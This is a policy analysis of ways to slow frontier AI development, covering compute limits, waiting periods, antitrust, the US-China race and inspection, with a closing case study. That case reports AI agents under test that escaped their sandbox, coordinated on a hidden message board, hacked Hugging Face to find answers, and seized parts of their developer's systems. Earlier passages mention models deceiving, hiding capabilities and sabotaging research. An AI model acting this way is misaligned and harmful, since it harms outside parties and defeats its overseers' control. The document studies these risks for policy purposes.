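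Lowering the growth rate causes a delay that grows each year. If effective compute grows fivefold a year instead of tenfold, a developer makes only 0.7 years of normal progress each calendar year, so it falls another 3.6 months behind. The last column of the table below shows how long it takes to reach a model with 1,000 times today's effective compute.

| Limit | Behind after one year | Behind after three years | Time to reach 1,000 times today's level |
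|---|---|---|---|
| None (tenfold growth a year) | 0 | 0 | 3 years |
| Halve effective compute once | 3.6 months | 3.6 months | 3.3 years |
| Fivefold growth a year | 3.6 months | 10.8 months | 4.3 years |
| 3.2-fold growth a year | 6 months | 18 months | 6 years |

These figures assume that capability depends only on effective compute and that the normal growth rate is constant. They also assume that a limit on chips does not slow the search for better algorithms, which makes the delays look too short, because researchers need chips for their experiments. Finally, they assume that developers do not save up chips and ideas to catch up later, which makes the delays look too long.

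A one-off cut in effective compute delays progress least when progress is fastest, which is when a government is most likely to want one. If AI doubled the speed of progress, effective compute would grow a hundredfold a year, and halving it would delay progress by only 1.8 months.

### Five instruments

| Instrument | What is measured | Who could check | How a developer might comply without slowing |
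|---|---|---|---|
| Limit on training compute | Operations in each training run | Auditors with chip records; large sites are also visible from outside | Find better algorithms, or use more compute when the model runs |
| Limit on perplexity | How well a model predicts unseen text | Evaluators with a shared test text | Improve the model after its initial training |
| Limit on AI that does AI research | Which models researchers use, and how old they are | Embedded evaluators with usage logs | Run more copies of an older model, or label the work as safety research |
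| Required shares of compute | Chip-hours spent on each purpose | Auditors with access to the computing clusters | Pick safety projects that also raise capability |
| Longer testing before release | Days of testing, and the results | Government or licensed testers | Keep using and improving the model internally |

### Limits on compute and on perplexity

A limit on training compute is the easiest to check, but it doesn't restrict improvements in algorithms. Epoch AI forecasts that the compute used in the largest training runs will grow 4.6-fold a year. If effective compute grows tenfold a year, better algorithms account for the remaining factor of about 2.2. Freezing the size of the largest runs would then cut progress to about a third of its normal pace.

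AI-assisted research would weaken that freeze. METR found an acceleration at Anthropic that was driven largely by AI, and it is confident that faster growth in training compute was not the cause, according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*. If AI doubled the speed of algorithmic progress, algorithms would improve 4.7-fold a year instead of 2.2-fold. The frozen developer would then still advance at two-thirds of its old pace, and the freeze would be half as effective as it would be without the AI speedup.

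OpenAI has proposed a measure that captures better algorithms as well. Pachocki (2026), in *Perplexity and Intelligence*, suggests that developers agree on limits based partly on perplexity, which measures how badly a model predicts the next token in text it has not seen. OpenAI reports its logarithm:

log-perplexity = −(1/N) × Σ log pᵢ

Here N is the number of tokens in the test text and pᵢ is the probability the model gave to the token that came next. Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Calls For Common AI Safety Limits, Warns Of Major Breakthroughs* gives scores of about 0.99 for GPT-3.5 and 0.91 for GPT-4. With natural logarithms, these correspond to typical probabilities of 37% and 40% for the right token. OpenAI noticed transformative abilities in cybersecurity and mathematics at scores below 0.8, which correspond to probabilities above 45%. It expects more such abilities at scores between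 0.7 and 0.68, or about 50%, but does not know what they will be.

Under Pachocki's plan, developers would agree not to pass a first limit until they reached a concrete milestone in monitoring AI, such as a successor to the monitors that read a model's written reasoning. An evaluator could check compliance by running the model on a secret text.

The main weakness is that perplexity doesn't reflect anything a developer does after the initial training. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, notes that GPT-4 and GPT-5.2 have similar scores although OpenAI released them almost three years apart. Reinforcement learning and longer reasoning account for most of the improvement between them. A perplexity limit set just beyond GPT-4 in 2023 would therefore have permitted nearly all the progress of the next three years. Scores also depend on the test text and on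 how each developer divides text into tokens, so they are difficult to compare across companies. Pachocki admits both problems and would use perplexity alongside other measurements. Adding capability tests would make the limit harder to evade, but it would also introduce the weaknesses of those tests, including that models can hide what they can do.

### Limits on AI that does AI research

If AI development accelerates because companies use AI to do the research, a regulator could restrict that use directly. Lifland and colleagues suggest that companies automate their research only with models that finished training at least nine months earlier. If effective compute grows tenfold a year, a nine-month-old model has less than a fifth as much as the newest one. The rule would also delay when a model becomes capable enough to sabotage research or shape its successor's goals to match its own.

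In November, Amodei proposed a shorter wait, or speed limit, as one of five principles for a law (*We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei, 2026). Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown* reports that developers would wait 60 to 90 days before using a powerful new model to build better ones, and Freedom Bunker adds that a qualified agency could extend the wait. Anthropic has adopted a 14-day wait for itself, exempting safety and security work.

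How much a waiting period slows research depends on how often new models arrive. METR learned of three internal Anthropic models that finished training between July and October, or roughly one every 45 days. If that pace continued and each model counted as a significant advance, a 14-day wait would let researchers use the newest model for 31 of every 45 days. Under a 90-day wait, they would always work with a model two generations old. The longer wait would slow research that depends on the newest models, while the 14-day wait would mainly give staff a short time to study each model before researchers use it.

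Both rules require someone to decide what counts as AI research. An engineer who asks the newest model to speed up a data-processing program may be improving a product, a safety test or the next training run. Evaluators could sample the logs to check. Even then, a developer could meet the rule by running ten times as many copies of an older model instead.

Fist and colleagues, at the think tank Institute for Progress, would wait for evidence before imposing anything. The government would first specify thresholds at which automated AI research is likely to pose severe risks. If a company crossed one, the government would give it incentives to move resources out of the riskiest research and into making automation safer or spreading the benefits of existing AI. Any measure should also

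- target only development that could do serious and irreversible harm;
- slow the spread of existing AI as little as possible;
- cost little, or bring clear benefits, even if the danger never appears;
- not put cautious companies and countries at a disadvantage; and
- not create a regulator that somebody could easily misuse.

This plan gives up the least if the fears are wrong. Its weakness is timing, because somebody has to notice when a company crosses the threshold. Anthropic already finds its own threshold for automated research hard to apply, and outsiders see far less. The AI Incident Reporting Act, a bill introduced in Congress in June 2026, would help by requiring reports on internal models that can materially accelerate AI research. A developer could still take the incentives, relabel some projects, and use the extra revenue from existing products to buy more chips.

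### Required shares of compute

Lifland and colleagues would also let a government control how developers divide their compute. In their example, a company would use at least 70% of its compute to serve outside customers and at least 25% for safety work, leaving at most 5% for everything else, including training more capable models. They would choose this rule or the nine-month rule, but not both.

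If a developer that spends half its compute on improving its models had to cut that share to 5%, the tenfold reduction would delay its progress by a year, assuming its compute grows tenfold annually. But a fixed share works like a one-off cut. As the company buys more chips, the compute available for development grows too, and development returns to its old pace unless the lack of chips also slows the search for better algorithms. The proposal would therefore have the government measure capabilities regularly and adjust the shares.

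Auditors would find it hard to tell safety work from capability work. Training models on human feedback began largely as safety research, but it also helped make chatbots commercially successful. Lifland and colleagues avoid the question by requiring companies to publish nearly all the code and results from the safety share. A developer gains little by passing off capability work as safety work if its rivals can read the results the next day. But dangerous findings would have to stay secret, so auditors would still need to judge the exceptions. The 70% share for outside customers has a different loophole, since a customer could be a friendly research company that uses the models to design better ones.

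The fourth option would limit risk itself. Independent assessors would estimate how much danger each company creates, and the government might require each company to keep the chance of an existential catastrophe below 1% per month. Unlike a limit on chips, this would reward companies for finding safer methods. The limit is less strict than it sounds, because a company that stayed at 1% for a year would create a total risk of 11%, and five such companies would create a combined risk of 45% if their risks were independent. Lifland and colleagues regard this as the ideal system but admit that its subjectivity makes it vulnerable to an incompetent or malicious government.

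### Why delaying release need not slow development

Longer testing before release protects customers and gives hospitals, banks and software companies time to prepare. But it does not stop a developer from using the model internally to build the next one, a problem that Musk's remark about withholding capabilities does not address.

Anthropic's recent progress shows how wide that gap can be. The Indian Express reports that the acceleration METR found came from unreleased systems. Employees who used the most capable one estimated that it made them about 12 times as productive, double what they had reported a few months earlier with Claude Mythos 5. People are poor judges of their own productivity, so the figure is weak evidence of a twelvefold gain, but it shows that a model can change a company's research before any customer sees it. Peter Wildeford, quoted in Mowshowitz's newsletter thezvi,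 observes that the acceleration appears only when internal models are counted along with public ones.

A law that only delayed every release by three months would not slow the developer's research. If effective compute grew tenfold a year, the delay would widen the gap in effective compute between internal and public models by a factor of 1.8. Outsiders would know less about the frontier, and the developer would have an even larger advantage over the people trying to defend against misuse of its models.

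Delaying a release would slow development somewhat if the developer needed the revenue to buy chips, or if rivals were learning from its released models. A government that wants a larger effect has to control internal use. Amodei's November principles would do this by requiring a risk assessment whenever a developer starts to train a frontier model or use it internally. According to Parekh (2026), in *AI*, testers could block internal training as well as release.

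### When competitors agree to slow down

The second step of Amodei's plan may be illegal without government help. The Sherman Act, America's main law against cartels, prohibits agreements that unreasonably restrain trade. Holland & Knight, a law firm, explains that courts treat a bare agreement to restrict output as illegal whatever its benefits. They judge other agreements by a "rule of reason", which weighs the benefits to competition against the harm. If OpenAI, Anthropic and Google promised one another to train models more slowly, a court could treat that promise as a bare agreement to restrict output.

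A safety motive might not protect developers from antitrust liability if they agree to delay. In 1978 the Supreme Court rejected an engineering society's argument that its ban on competitive bidding protected the public from badly designed structures. Suspicion of such agreements is reasonable because frontier training is expensive. Developers that all delay can save money without losing customers to one another, while the customers wait longer for a better product. Mark Zuckerberg of Meta, who opposed Amodei's plan, said that companies should police themselves without a cartel.

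Holland & Knight contrast an agreement to slow capabilities with one to invest jointly in safety research while each company sets its own timetable. The second is much easier to defend, but it does not solve the problem of competitive pressure. The companies have several ways to get further protection:

| Route | What it would allow | Limitation |
|---|---|---|
| A law that sets the same limit for every developer | Slower development without any agreement between companies | Congress has to pass it |
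| A specific exemption from Congress | Agreements under official supervision | The same, and the exemption could shelter a real cartel |
| National Cooperative Research and Production Act | Joint safety research under the rule of reason, with lower damages if the companies notify the government | Probably does not cover an agreement to slow down |
| Defense Production Act | A legal defence for companies that follow a voluntary agreement sponsored by the government | The President's administration has to want the agreement |
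| A letter from the Justice Department | Assurance that the department does not intend to sue | Private plaintiffs can still sue for triple damages |

The first route, a law, is the simplest because competitors do not have to negotiate with one another. Companies may also lobby for it together. Without any agreement, each company can admit evaluators or delay its own training. Publicly offering to slow down if rivals do the same is somewhat risky, because the Federal Trade Commission has treated invitations to collude as unlawful.

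### What the extra time would have to buy

Amodei thinks slowing down would have made little sense in 2023, because the models of the time were too simple to teach researchers much about dangerous ones. Today's models can deceive, cheat and attack computers, so researchers can study those behaviours directly. Amodei believes an extra year or two could greatly reduce the danger if developers spent it on aligning models with human values, understanding their internal workings, testing them and running their own operations more carefully.

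The delay helps only if it slows capability more than safety work. Suppose dangerous models are 18 months away and adequate safeguards would take 30 months at the present rate, so the safeguards would arrive a year too late. Halving the pace of capability growth would move the dangerous models to 36 months.

| Effect of the slowdown on safety research | Safeguards ready after | Result |
|---|---|---|
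| None | 30 months | Six months early |
| A third slower | 45 months | Nine months late |
| Half as fast | 60 months | Two years late |

Safety research could easily slow down too, because it uses the same chips and benefits from better models. Compute limits should therefore exempt safety work, as the 25% share is meant to do, and so should the waiting periods.

Companies could also waste the time by improving products or storing up algorithms until the limit ends. Soares doubts that human security measures would help once AI is improving itself in earnest. If he is right, a year spent on them would achieve little. In *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, Mowshowitz complains that Amodei gives no reason in the November essay for his claim that AI can be built safely.

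These objections count most against a delay with a fixed length and no stated purpose. OpenAI's proposal is better in this respect because developers would have to reach a particular goal in monitoring before they passed the next limit. But nobody knows when they will reach it, and if the research failed, pacing would turn into a pause. OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future* appears to accept this, saying that the company would rather never build superintelligence than build it in a way that surrenders human control.

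### What companies have done since September

Anthropic released Claude Opus 5.5 ten days after Amodei's essay, and OpenAI unveiled GPT-6 Sol within minutes. Google released four Gemini 4 models between mid-October and 18 November, and Anthropic released Claude Fable 5.2 on 9 November. Anthropic's head of product management for research told CNBC that the company had called for "pacing, not pausing". That is consistent with the essay, but a call to slow down should have some visible effect, and until the end of November it was hard to see one in the release schedule.

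On 29 September, President Trump and six AI companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) describes it as voluntary. Each company is to have technical controls, an internal team that checks them, an independent auditor and a board committee to oversee the rest. Business Standard's *US AI accord* notes that the accord does not specify a common auditor or testing method. The accord also does not limit training or the use of AI in research, so a company could comply in full and still speed up development.

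Outside evaluators have made more progress. Six METR researchers have had employee-like access at Anthropic since mid-October, according to Punto Informatico's *Anthropic rallenta lo sviluppo dei modelli e chiede una legge*. Mowshowitz thinks the access falls short of what Anthropic and OpenAI promised, because both have trade secrets to protect. METR met the same obstacle in a separate investigation. Its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative. Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder quoted in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), replied that publishing it could show other developers how to go faster. Although that is a good reason to keep the evidence from the public, it is a poor reason to keep it from a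 regulator.

OpenAI paused training and evaluation of its most capable models in September for safety and security work. In November it published its perplexity scores, which somewhat weakened its competitive position. Anthropic followed on 30 November with its largest steps so far. It has postponed the initial training of its next model from November to January, stopped general releases of new frontier models until it can better detect misuse, and begun moving more than 100 additional technical staff to safety and security.

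If effective compute grows tenfold a year, a six-week delay means forgoing an increase of about 30%. The real loss is probably smaller, because Anthropic's researchers can keep improving their methods and start the January run with better ones. Critics suspected that the company had missed its schedule. Its share prospectus had disclosed the delay in October and described it as protection against theft of the model. This suggests that security was a real reason, but also that the decision came before the November plan. Parekh reports that Amodei describes all these measures as experiments, not permanent commitments, so Anthropic can end them whenever it chooses.

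## Whether one country can slow down alone

Amodei wants democratic countries to start slowing down before they have an agreement with China. He accepts that Chinese projects will pull ahead if these countries slow by more than their lead, a limit that the GovAI researcher Qian quotes in *Why the US May Never Feel Comfortable Pacing*. Many American politicians doubt that there is any room to slow down. House Speaker Mike Johnson said in September that the country would lose its competitive edge under a moratorium, according to Global Times' *US AI ‘slow down vs no moratorium’ is not real conflict*.

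### The race as a game

Suppose the United States and China each choose whether to race or to slow down. Let V be what a country gains by being ahead and loses by being behind. Let D₁ be the expected harm to each country from an AI catastrophe if only one of them races, and D₂ the expected harm to each if both do. Assume there is no harm if both slow down. With V at 6, D₁ at 4 and D₂ at 8, the payoffs are as follows, with the American payoff first.

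| | China slows | China races |
|---|---|---|
| **United States slows** | 0, 0 | −10, 2 |
| **United States races** | 2, −10 | −8, −8 |

The United States does better by racing whatever China does, because it gets 2 instead of 0 if China slows down and −8 instead of −10 if China races. China faces the same choice, so both race and each gets −8, when each could have had 0 if both had slowed down. Game theorists call this a prisoner's dilemma.

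Slowing down against a racing rival is a losing move when

V > D₂ − D₁

The left side is the loss from falling behind, and the right side is the danger a country removes by slowing down. Different values would produce a different game.

| Assumption | V | D₁ | D₂ | Best choice if the rival races | Best choice if the rival slows |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| As above | 6 | 4 | 8 | Race | Race |
| Even one racing country is very dangerous | 6 | 8 | 12 | Race | Slow |
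| Being ahead is worth less | 3 | 4 | 8 | Slow | Slow |

In the first game, each country would be tempted to cheat, so an agreement would need both monitoring and penalties. In the second, monitoring would be enough, because each country would keep the agreement as long as it could see the other keeping it. In the third, neither country needs an agreement.

People who favour racing usually think V is enormous. Lawfare describes a belief among the participants that the winner will "rule the world" and that the loser could face annihilation in a war. But the game also assumes that a country falls behind if it slows down, and that its rival keeps going at the same speed. If the United States has a large enough lead, it can slow down for a while and stay ahead, so it doesn't lose V. If Chinese developers depend on American models, they will slow down too, which removes more of the danger. Researchers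 can estimate both the lead and the dependence.

### How far behind Chinese models are

The usual way to measure China's lag behind the United States in AI is to find when an American model first matched the best Chinese model's score on a set of tests. 80,000 Hours' *China’s AI runs on American chips* gives a lag of six and a half months across dozens of tests. Tom's Hardware's *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind* cites Mozilla's September estimate of a three-to-six-month lag for models that anyone can download, many of them Chinese, and suggests that the gap could grow to nine months. President Trump has claimed an American lead of at least a year and perhaps 18 months, without saying how it was measured.

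Some figures that sound alarming measure the gap between American and Chinese models in performance rather than time. Global Times cites Stanford University's 2026 AI Index, which found that the best Chinese model trailed the best American one by 2.7% in overall performance. When models are close to the maximum score on a test, the last few points can take many months to gain, so a small difference in scores could still mean a lag of half a year.

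The answer also depends on when the question is asked. Associated Press' *As the World Debates the Risks of AI* (2026) reports that Kimi K3, made by the Beijing company Moonshot AI, ranked third in the world soon after its release in July but had fallen to ninth by mid-September. It also quotes Samm Sacks of Johns Hopkins University calling the gap "narrow and fragile".

A December 2026 analysis in ChinaTalk, a newsletter on China and technology, adds about two months to Epoch AI's average gap of about seven months. Epoch dates models by their public release, but American developers often keep their best models internal for months, while Chinese developers tend to release theirs quickly. The correction is rough but goes in the right direction, because a race depends on what each country has, including models it has not released.

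### What Chinese developers gain by following

The ChinaTalk analysis then uses an estimate by the Institute for Progress to gauge how far behind China would be without American work to follow. The leading American developers have about 16 times as much computing power as the Chinese ones, and past trends suggest that this should put the Americans 13 months ahead. The institute estimates that distillation, training on American models' outputs, cuts that lead by about six and a half months. That leaves a lag close to the one Epoch measured, and implies that China would be 13 to 14 months behind if it had to work alone.

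Distillation is one of several ways to follow a leader. The analysis compares them all to drafting in a bicycle race, where the second rider saves energy by staying behind the first.

| Channel | What the follower gains | What could restrict it |
|---|---|---|
| Distillation | Skills that the leader developed through expensive reinforcement learning | Blocking suspicious accounts and hiding the model's reasoning |
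| Published or leaked methods | Knowledge of which ideas work, without paying for the failures | Secrecy, which also slows safety research |
| Second-hand training data | The same tasks and datasets some months later, at a much lower price | Exclusive contracts with suppliers |
| Theft | Algorithms, or a whole model | Better security at American developers |
| American chips | More computing power than Chinese factories can supply | Export controls |

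The evidence for distillation is good. Hindustan Times' *China increasingly depends on copying American AI* describes a study in which a small DeepSeek model learned from 800,000 examples produced by the company's most powerful model, and the small model's score on a mathematics test rose from 14.6% to 45.8%. Anthropic reported in September that five Chinese companies had collected more than 180 million messages from its models in five months. It has since made copying harder, and says the amount of data harvested has fallen by 90 to 99%.

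That reduction may not last. Resellers in China offer access to Claude through foreign intermediaries. Hiding a model's reasoning also does little to protect its coding skills, because customers can still see the code it writes and the actions it takes, and a follower can run the code to check that it works.

China denies the American accusations, and Fudan University's *America’s “Adversarial Distillation” Crackdown and the Politics of Global AI Innovation* (2026) calls distillation a widely accepted industry technique. But some Chinese developers see a strategic problem with the practice. AI Under Heaven's *The Imitation Trap* reports that Zhang Yiming, the founder of ByteDance, banned its AI division from distilling other companies' models. Zhang reportedly argued that copying Claude could close the gap but would make it hard to move ahead.

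### If America limited compute

ChinaTalk concludes that limits on compute or on automated research would shrink the United States' lead considerably but probably not eliminate it, because each step in capability takes several times more compute. If a 16-fold compute advantage, or four doublings, gives a 13-month lead, each doubling adds a little over three months. American developers would then lose about three months of their lead by giving up half their compute, or six and a half months by giving up three quarters.

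A continuing slowdown would eventually use up the lead. How long that takes depends on whether Chinese developers, now seven months behind, could continue at full speed or would soon be limited by their compute, which alone would put them about 13.5 months behind.

| American progress | Time until China draws level, from 7 months behind | From 13.5 months behind |
|---|---|---|
| Stops completely | 7 months | 13.5 months |
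| Continues at half speed | 14 months | 27 months |
| Continues at two-thirds speed | 21 months | 40.5 months |

The United States can delay its progress by at most the length of its lead without falling behind China, no matter how gradually it slows down. Working at half speed for 14 months, for example, would delay it by seven months. Amodei wants an extra year or two for safety work. A one-year delay is possible only if the lead is close to the larger figure, and a two-year delay would require a wider lead or Chinese cooperation.

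These estimates are uncertain because the 13 months come from past scaling and the value of distillation comes from a few experiments. The relationship between compute and progress could also change once AI does most AI research. A Chinese developer that automated its research during an American slowdown might advance much faster than expected from its compute, although it would still have fewer chips to run the automated researchers on.

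Lifland and colleagues argue that an American slowdown would slow China as well, because Chinese companies would have weaker models to distill and worse algorithms to steal. That works only while Chinese companies are following American ones. If Anthropic and OpenAI succeed in stopping distillation, the American lead should grow, but a later American slowdown will do less to hold China back. Supporters of a unilateral slowdown therefore can't count the full gain from stopping distillation and also assume that a slowdown would hold China back as much as before.

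### If America delayed releases

ChinaTalk's result for release delays is more favourable. If American developers held each model back for an extra six months, Chinese developers would have nothing newer to learn from in the meantime, and the real gap would stay the same or widen.

An example shows how this works and where it stops working. Suppose Chinese developers match each American model seven months after its release and, working alone, could stay within 13.5 months of the American frontier.

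| Time American models stay internal | Gap between the best models in existence | Gap between the best models on sale |
|---|---|---|
| 2 months | 9 months | 7 months |
| 6 months | 13 months | 7 months |
| 12 months | 13.5 months | 1.5 months |

Delaying releases by six months widens America's real lead over China without shrinking its lead in publicly available models. A year's delay adds almost nothing more to the real lead and leaves American hospitals and banks with models barely better than the Chinese ones attackers can download. Release delays protect the lead partly because they do little to slow development.

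### What export controls add

The United States has restricted sales of advanced chips to China since 2022. Chinese developers responded by renting computing power abroad. Hindustan Times' *US curbs open up to scrutiny key pathway Chinese AI labs use* quotes the policy researcher Ryan Fedasiuk, who says Moonshot trained Kimi K3 on servers in Thailand.

On 16 November 2026, the Commerce Department moved to close this route. Exporters now need a licence to supply chips to any foreign data center that gives Chinese companies more computing power than about 760 Nvidia H100 chips, according to ChinaTalk's *Remote Access Buys Six Months of AI Lead*. If each chip performed 4 × 10^14 useful operations a second, that many chips would perform just under 10^25 operations in a year. A Chinese company could still rent enough computing power to adapt a model, but not enough at a single such data center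 to train a frontier model in a reasonable time.

ChinaTalk estimates that chips rented abroad make up about a fifth of China's AI compute, and a third of what it can use to train its most advanced models. The Institute for Progress, cited in Mint's *America's new chip controls will hit China's AI industry hard*, puts the rented share at nearly a quarter and estimates that smuggled chips make up another fifth.

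ChinaTalk's headline figure is six months of extra lead. Losing a third of its best compute would set China back only about two months, by the relationship between compute and time used above, so the six-month figure presumably includes chips that Chinese companies would have rented later. Either way, the gain depends on enforcement. The department will judge each licence application individually and has published no criteria, and the rule does not clearly cover data centers inside the United States. Mint also reports that middlemen might lease computing power in Japan or Kazakhstan.

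US restrictions are starting to affect Chinese AI companies. Tencent's president has said that training of its models will slow down. In The Korea Times' *US chip restrictions cast shadow over Chinese AI labs* (2026), the Shanghai investor Bob Chen calls the chip rules and the measures against distillation a "total lockdown" in the short term. Large companies have other income and stockpiles of Nvidia chips, while smaller ones such as DeepSeek and Moonshot have less of both.

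Over several years the controls may matter less, because they give Chinese companies a stronger reason to buy Chinese chips. Alibaba is already training its next Qwen models on its own chips. According to Hindustan Times' *America’s new chip controls will hit China’s AI industry hard*, the memory maker CXMT has begun producing a type of advanced memory that its South Korean rivals first shipped in 2022, but only a fifth of the output is usable. A slowdown of a year or so is therefore much safer for the American lead than one of five or ten years.

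### How large a lead is enough

David Sacks has argued that because America's lead over China is only six to nine months, "every month counts". This is a fair objection to an American pause of a year or more with nothing to slow China, but a poor one to audits, incident reports and whistleblower protection, which take up little of a developer's time or compute. Astral Codex Ten's *Why AI Safety Won't Make America Lose The Race With China* argues that the effect of AI safety measures on the race is so small that nobody can be sure whether it is positive or negative.

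China's experience supports this. In ChinaTalk's *China's Mythos Moment*, Matt Sheehan of the Carnegie Endowment, an American think tank, recalls that Chinese companies held back models for three to six months in 2023 while regulators wrote the rules for generative AI. Testing and registration still take employees many hours. Yet Carnegie Endowment (2026) judges that China built the world's most detailed AI regulations without dramatically slowing innovation.

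Qian doubts that a larger lead would change many minds. When Qian asked people in Washington how far ahead the United States needed to be before it could slow down, nobody had a clear answer, and their policies implied that a bigger lead was always better. People also worry about Chinese advantages that matter little at the frontier. China generates about twice as much electricity as the United States, but it cannot use the extra power for advanced AI without more advanced chips. And of 100 Chinese-origin researchers who worked at American institutions in 2019, 87 still did in 2025.

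Qian's criticism is persuasive because a condition that nobody has defined can never be met. A government could define it by publishing an estimate of the country's lead that counts internal models, and stating how many months of that lead it is prepared to give up for safety.

### What inspectors would have to check

If both countries agreed to limit training, each would need to know how many advanced chips the other had, where they were, and whether anyone was using them for a forbidden training run. Counting chips is not precise enough by itself. If a country had a million chips and inspectors could account for 97% of them, the missing 30,000 could complete a run of 10^26 operations in a little over three months.

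| Method | Can governments use it now? | What it could miss |
|---|---|---|
| Counting chips from sales records and tracking their location | Partly; Nvidia announced tracking technology on 30 November | Smuggled chips, and Chinese ones unless Beijing opens its factories' records |
| Watching large sites and their power supply from outside | Yes | What the computers are doing |
| Sending inspectors to read logs, examine hardware and question staff | Yes, if both governments let them in | Undeclared sites and falsified logs |
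| Chips that prove cryptographically what they have computed | Not yet on a large scale | Older chips without the feature |

AI Frontiers' *An International AI Slowdown Is Ready Whenever Politicians Are* argues that simple inspections would make a large secret training run extremely difficult. This is probably right for a single run on tens of thousands of chips at a known site. Reinforcement learning is harder to police because much of it consists of running a model many times, which can look like serving customers. Qian cites a projection that training after the initial run would make up 55% of OpenAI and Anthropic's combined compute by late 2026. Inspectors would therefore need to examine detailed logs as well as the building.

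Detailed logs can also reveal trade and military secrets. War on the Rocks' *Proving the Negative* compares this to the 1963 nuclear test ban talks, when the Soviet Union offered three inspections a year and the United States wanted seven. More inspections would have given more assurance but also more chances to spy. The two sides never agreed on a number, and that year's treaty did not cover underground tests, which were the ones that needed inspections.

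The article considers a more modest agreement, under which each country could continue its large training runs but would declare them and allow monitoring. This would give both sides warning without slowing anyone down. Even so, it might not attract a country that expected its lead to bring a lasting advantage. In September, President Trump gave that reason for keeping China out: "When you're leading, you don't open it up to each other."

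### Using pressure to get an agreement

China has its own reasons to refuse. The state-owned China Daily called Amodei's proposal a "self-serving bid for profit", according to Trivium China Podcast's *China Isn't Ignoring AI risk. It's rejecting America's Version of It*. Kendra Schaefer, an analyst on the podcast, thinks China takes AI risk seriously but will not accept that its own progress is the problem.

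Goldstein and Salib (2026) argue in *How to Make an AI Deal With China* that China will never agree to a deal that keeps it permanently in second place, so the United States should be ready to threaten "throttling" to bring about a mutual slowdown. Restricting the supply of chips is the obvious way to do this.

In the first game above, China gains 2 by racing while the United States slows down. A penalty greater than 2 would make slowing down China's better choice, but only if China could avoid the penalty by slowing down. American controls that stay in place whether or not China races weaken China without giving it a reason to slow down. The United States would have to offer to relax some of them in return for verified limits, giving up part of the lead it is now trying to widen. It would also have to make a binding commitment to slow down, because in the same game it gains by racing once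 China has slowed down.

China can apply pressure too. *As Trump basks in summit pomp, China's Xi strengthens his hand* (2026) reports that China's shipments of rare earths, minerals that key industries need, are still far below what they were before the trade war escalated in 2025. A threat over chips could therefore lead to a wider trade conflict before it led to an agreement on AI. Such a threat is still a more realistic way to reach an agreement than asking China to accept second place and offering nothing in return.

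### What the two governments wrote down in 2026

The American and Chinese governments held their first official talks on AI in Geneva in May 2024. Later that year, Presidents Biden and Xi affirmed that humans should control any decision to use nuclear weapons. Asia Society's *A Pragmatic Roadmap for the Bureaucratic Complexities* says the Geneva channel did not continue after the American administration changed. Talks resumed at the highest level in 2026.

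| Meeting | Written statements on AI | Only spoken |
|---|---|---|
| Washington, September | A dialogue on risks and benefits, and a channel for reporting AI incidents | Trump: America will not put on the brakes |
| Shenzhen, November | China's account: the countries should communicate and coordinate on safety risks and keep AI under human control | Trump: "joint guardrails"; Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent: humans must be involved in major military action |

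The September commitment is the firmest because both governments published nearly identical wording, quoted in *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026). A direct channel could help if an escaped AI agent from one country attacked computers in the other and officials there mistook the attack for a deliberate one. But EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) found no public information on who would staff the channel or what would happen after an alert.

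The Shenzhen meeting produced less in writing. Xinhua's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026) has one sentence on AI, which it attributes to Xi alone. KJZZ's *Trump touts meeting with Xi and Putin but offers few results* (2026) found no details of the guardrails or of when the two countries would negotiate them. VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* reports that the understanding on military decisions appeared in no written statement.

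Before the meeting, Bessent said he also expected the two sides to exchange methods for testing advanced models before release, according to *US-China AI cooperation and competition* (2026). Exchanging them would be useful even without a slowdown, since a mutual limit based on capability would need tests that both governments trust. None of the published statements mentions inspections, chip counts or limits on training. Trump and Xi are due to meet again in Miami on 14 and 15 December, before their trade truce expires on 10 January, according to Sky News Arabia's *الصين ترد على تحذير واشنطن لشركاتها قبيل قمة ميامي*.

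## Three cases tested against each approach

In the first case, which is real, OpenAI models under test broke into another company's computers in July 2026. The other two cases and their numbers are invented. In one, a hospital tool gives worse advice to one group of patients. In the other, a model that anyone can download turns out to be dangerous.

### The July 2026 break-in

OpenAI was measuring how well two models could attack computers. One was GPT-5.6 Sol, launched as a product that month, and the other was a research model it never meant to release. The models worked as agents in a closed environment, with some safeguards turned off so that the test would show their full ability. Many of the agents got onto the internet and broke into Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and datasets, to look for the answers instead of solving the problems themselves.

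The timeline combines OpenAI's technical report with Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026).

| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| 12–13 May | During training, agents start leaving notes for one another in a shared software store, which becomes a message board |
| 26 May | Agents reach the internet without permission; around this time, an OpenAI team notices some of this activity |
| 27 June | A security alert leads staff to the message board, but those on call advise that the test need not stop |
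| 4–6 July | The agents' activity crashes the store; OpenAI finds that someone has taken control of it and blocks the known routes |
| 7 July | Testing resumes |
| 8 July | Agents build a new message board and reach the internet again |
| 11–13 July | Agents break into Hugging Face |
| 16 July | Hugging Face discloses the attack without knowing who was behind it |
| 19–20 July | A new alert leads OpenAI to its own agents, and then to Hugging Face |
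| 21 July | OpenAI announces that its models were responsible |
| 25 July | OpenAI stops all training and use of the research model |

The agents ran their own code on 41 parts of Hugging Face's data-processing system, gained administrator access to some of its computers, and took private data and four private code repositories. Hugging Face had to rebuild machines and replace passwords and keys, but it found no tampering with its public models and datasets. About 1,200 agents found the message board and 700 joined the attack, according to Mission Local, a San Francisco news site.

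In its first statement, OpenAI (2026) said that its security team had discovered the activity internally. According to the later technical report, however, the alert on 19 July concerned agents that were taking over part of OpenAI's own systems. OpenAI linked them to the break-in only after it found Hugging Face credentials among their files and asked Hugging Face about them. Hugging Face had already detected and stopped the attack on its own.

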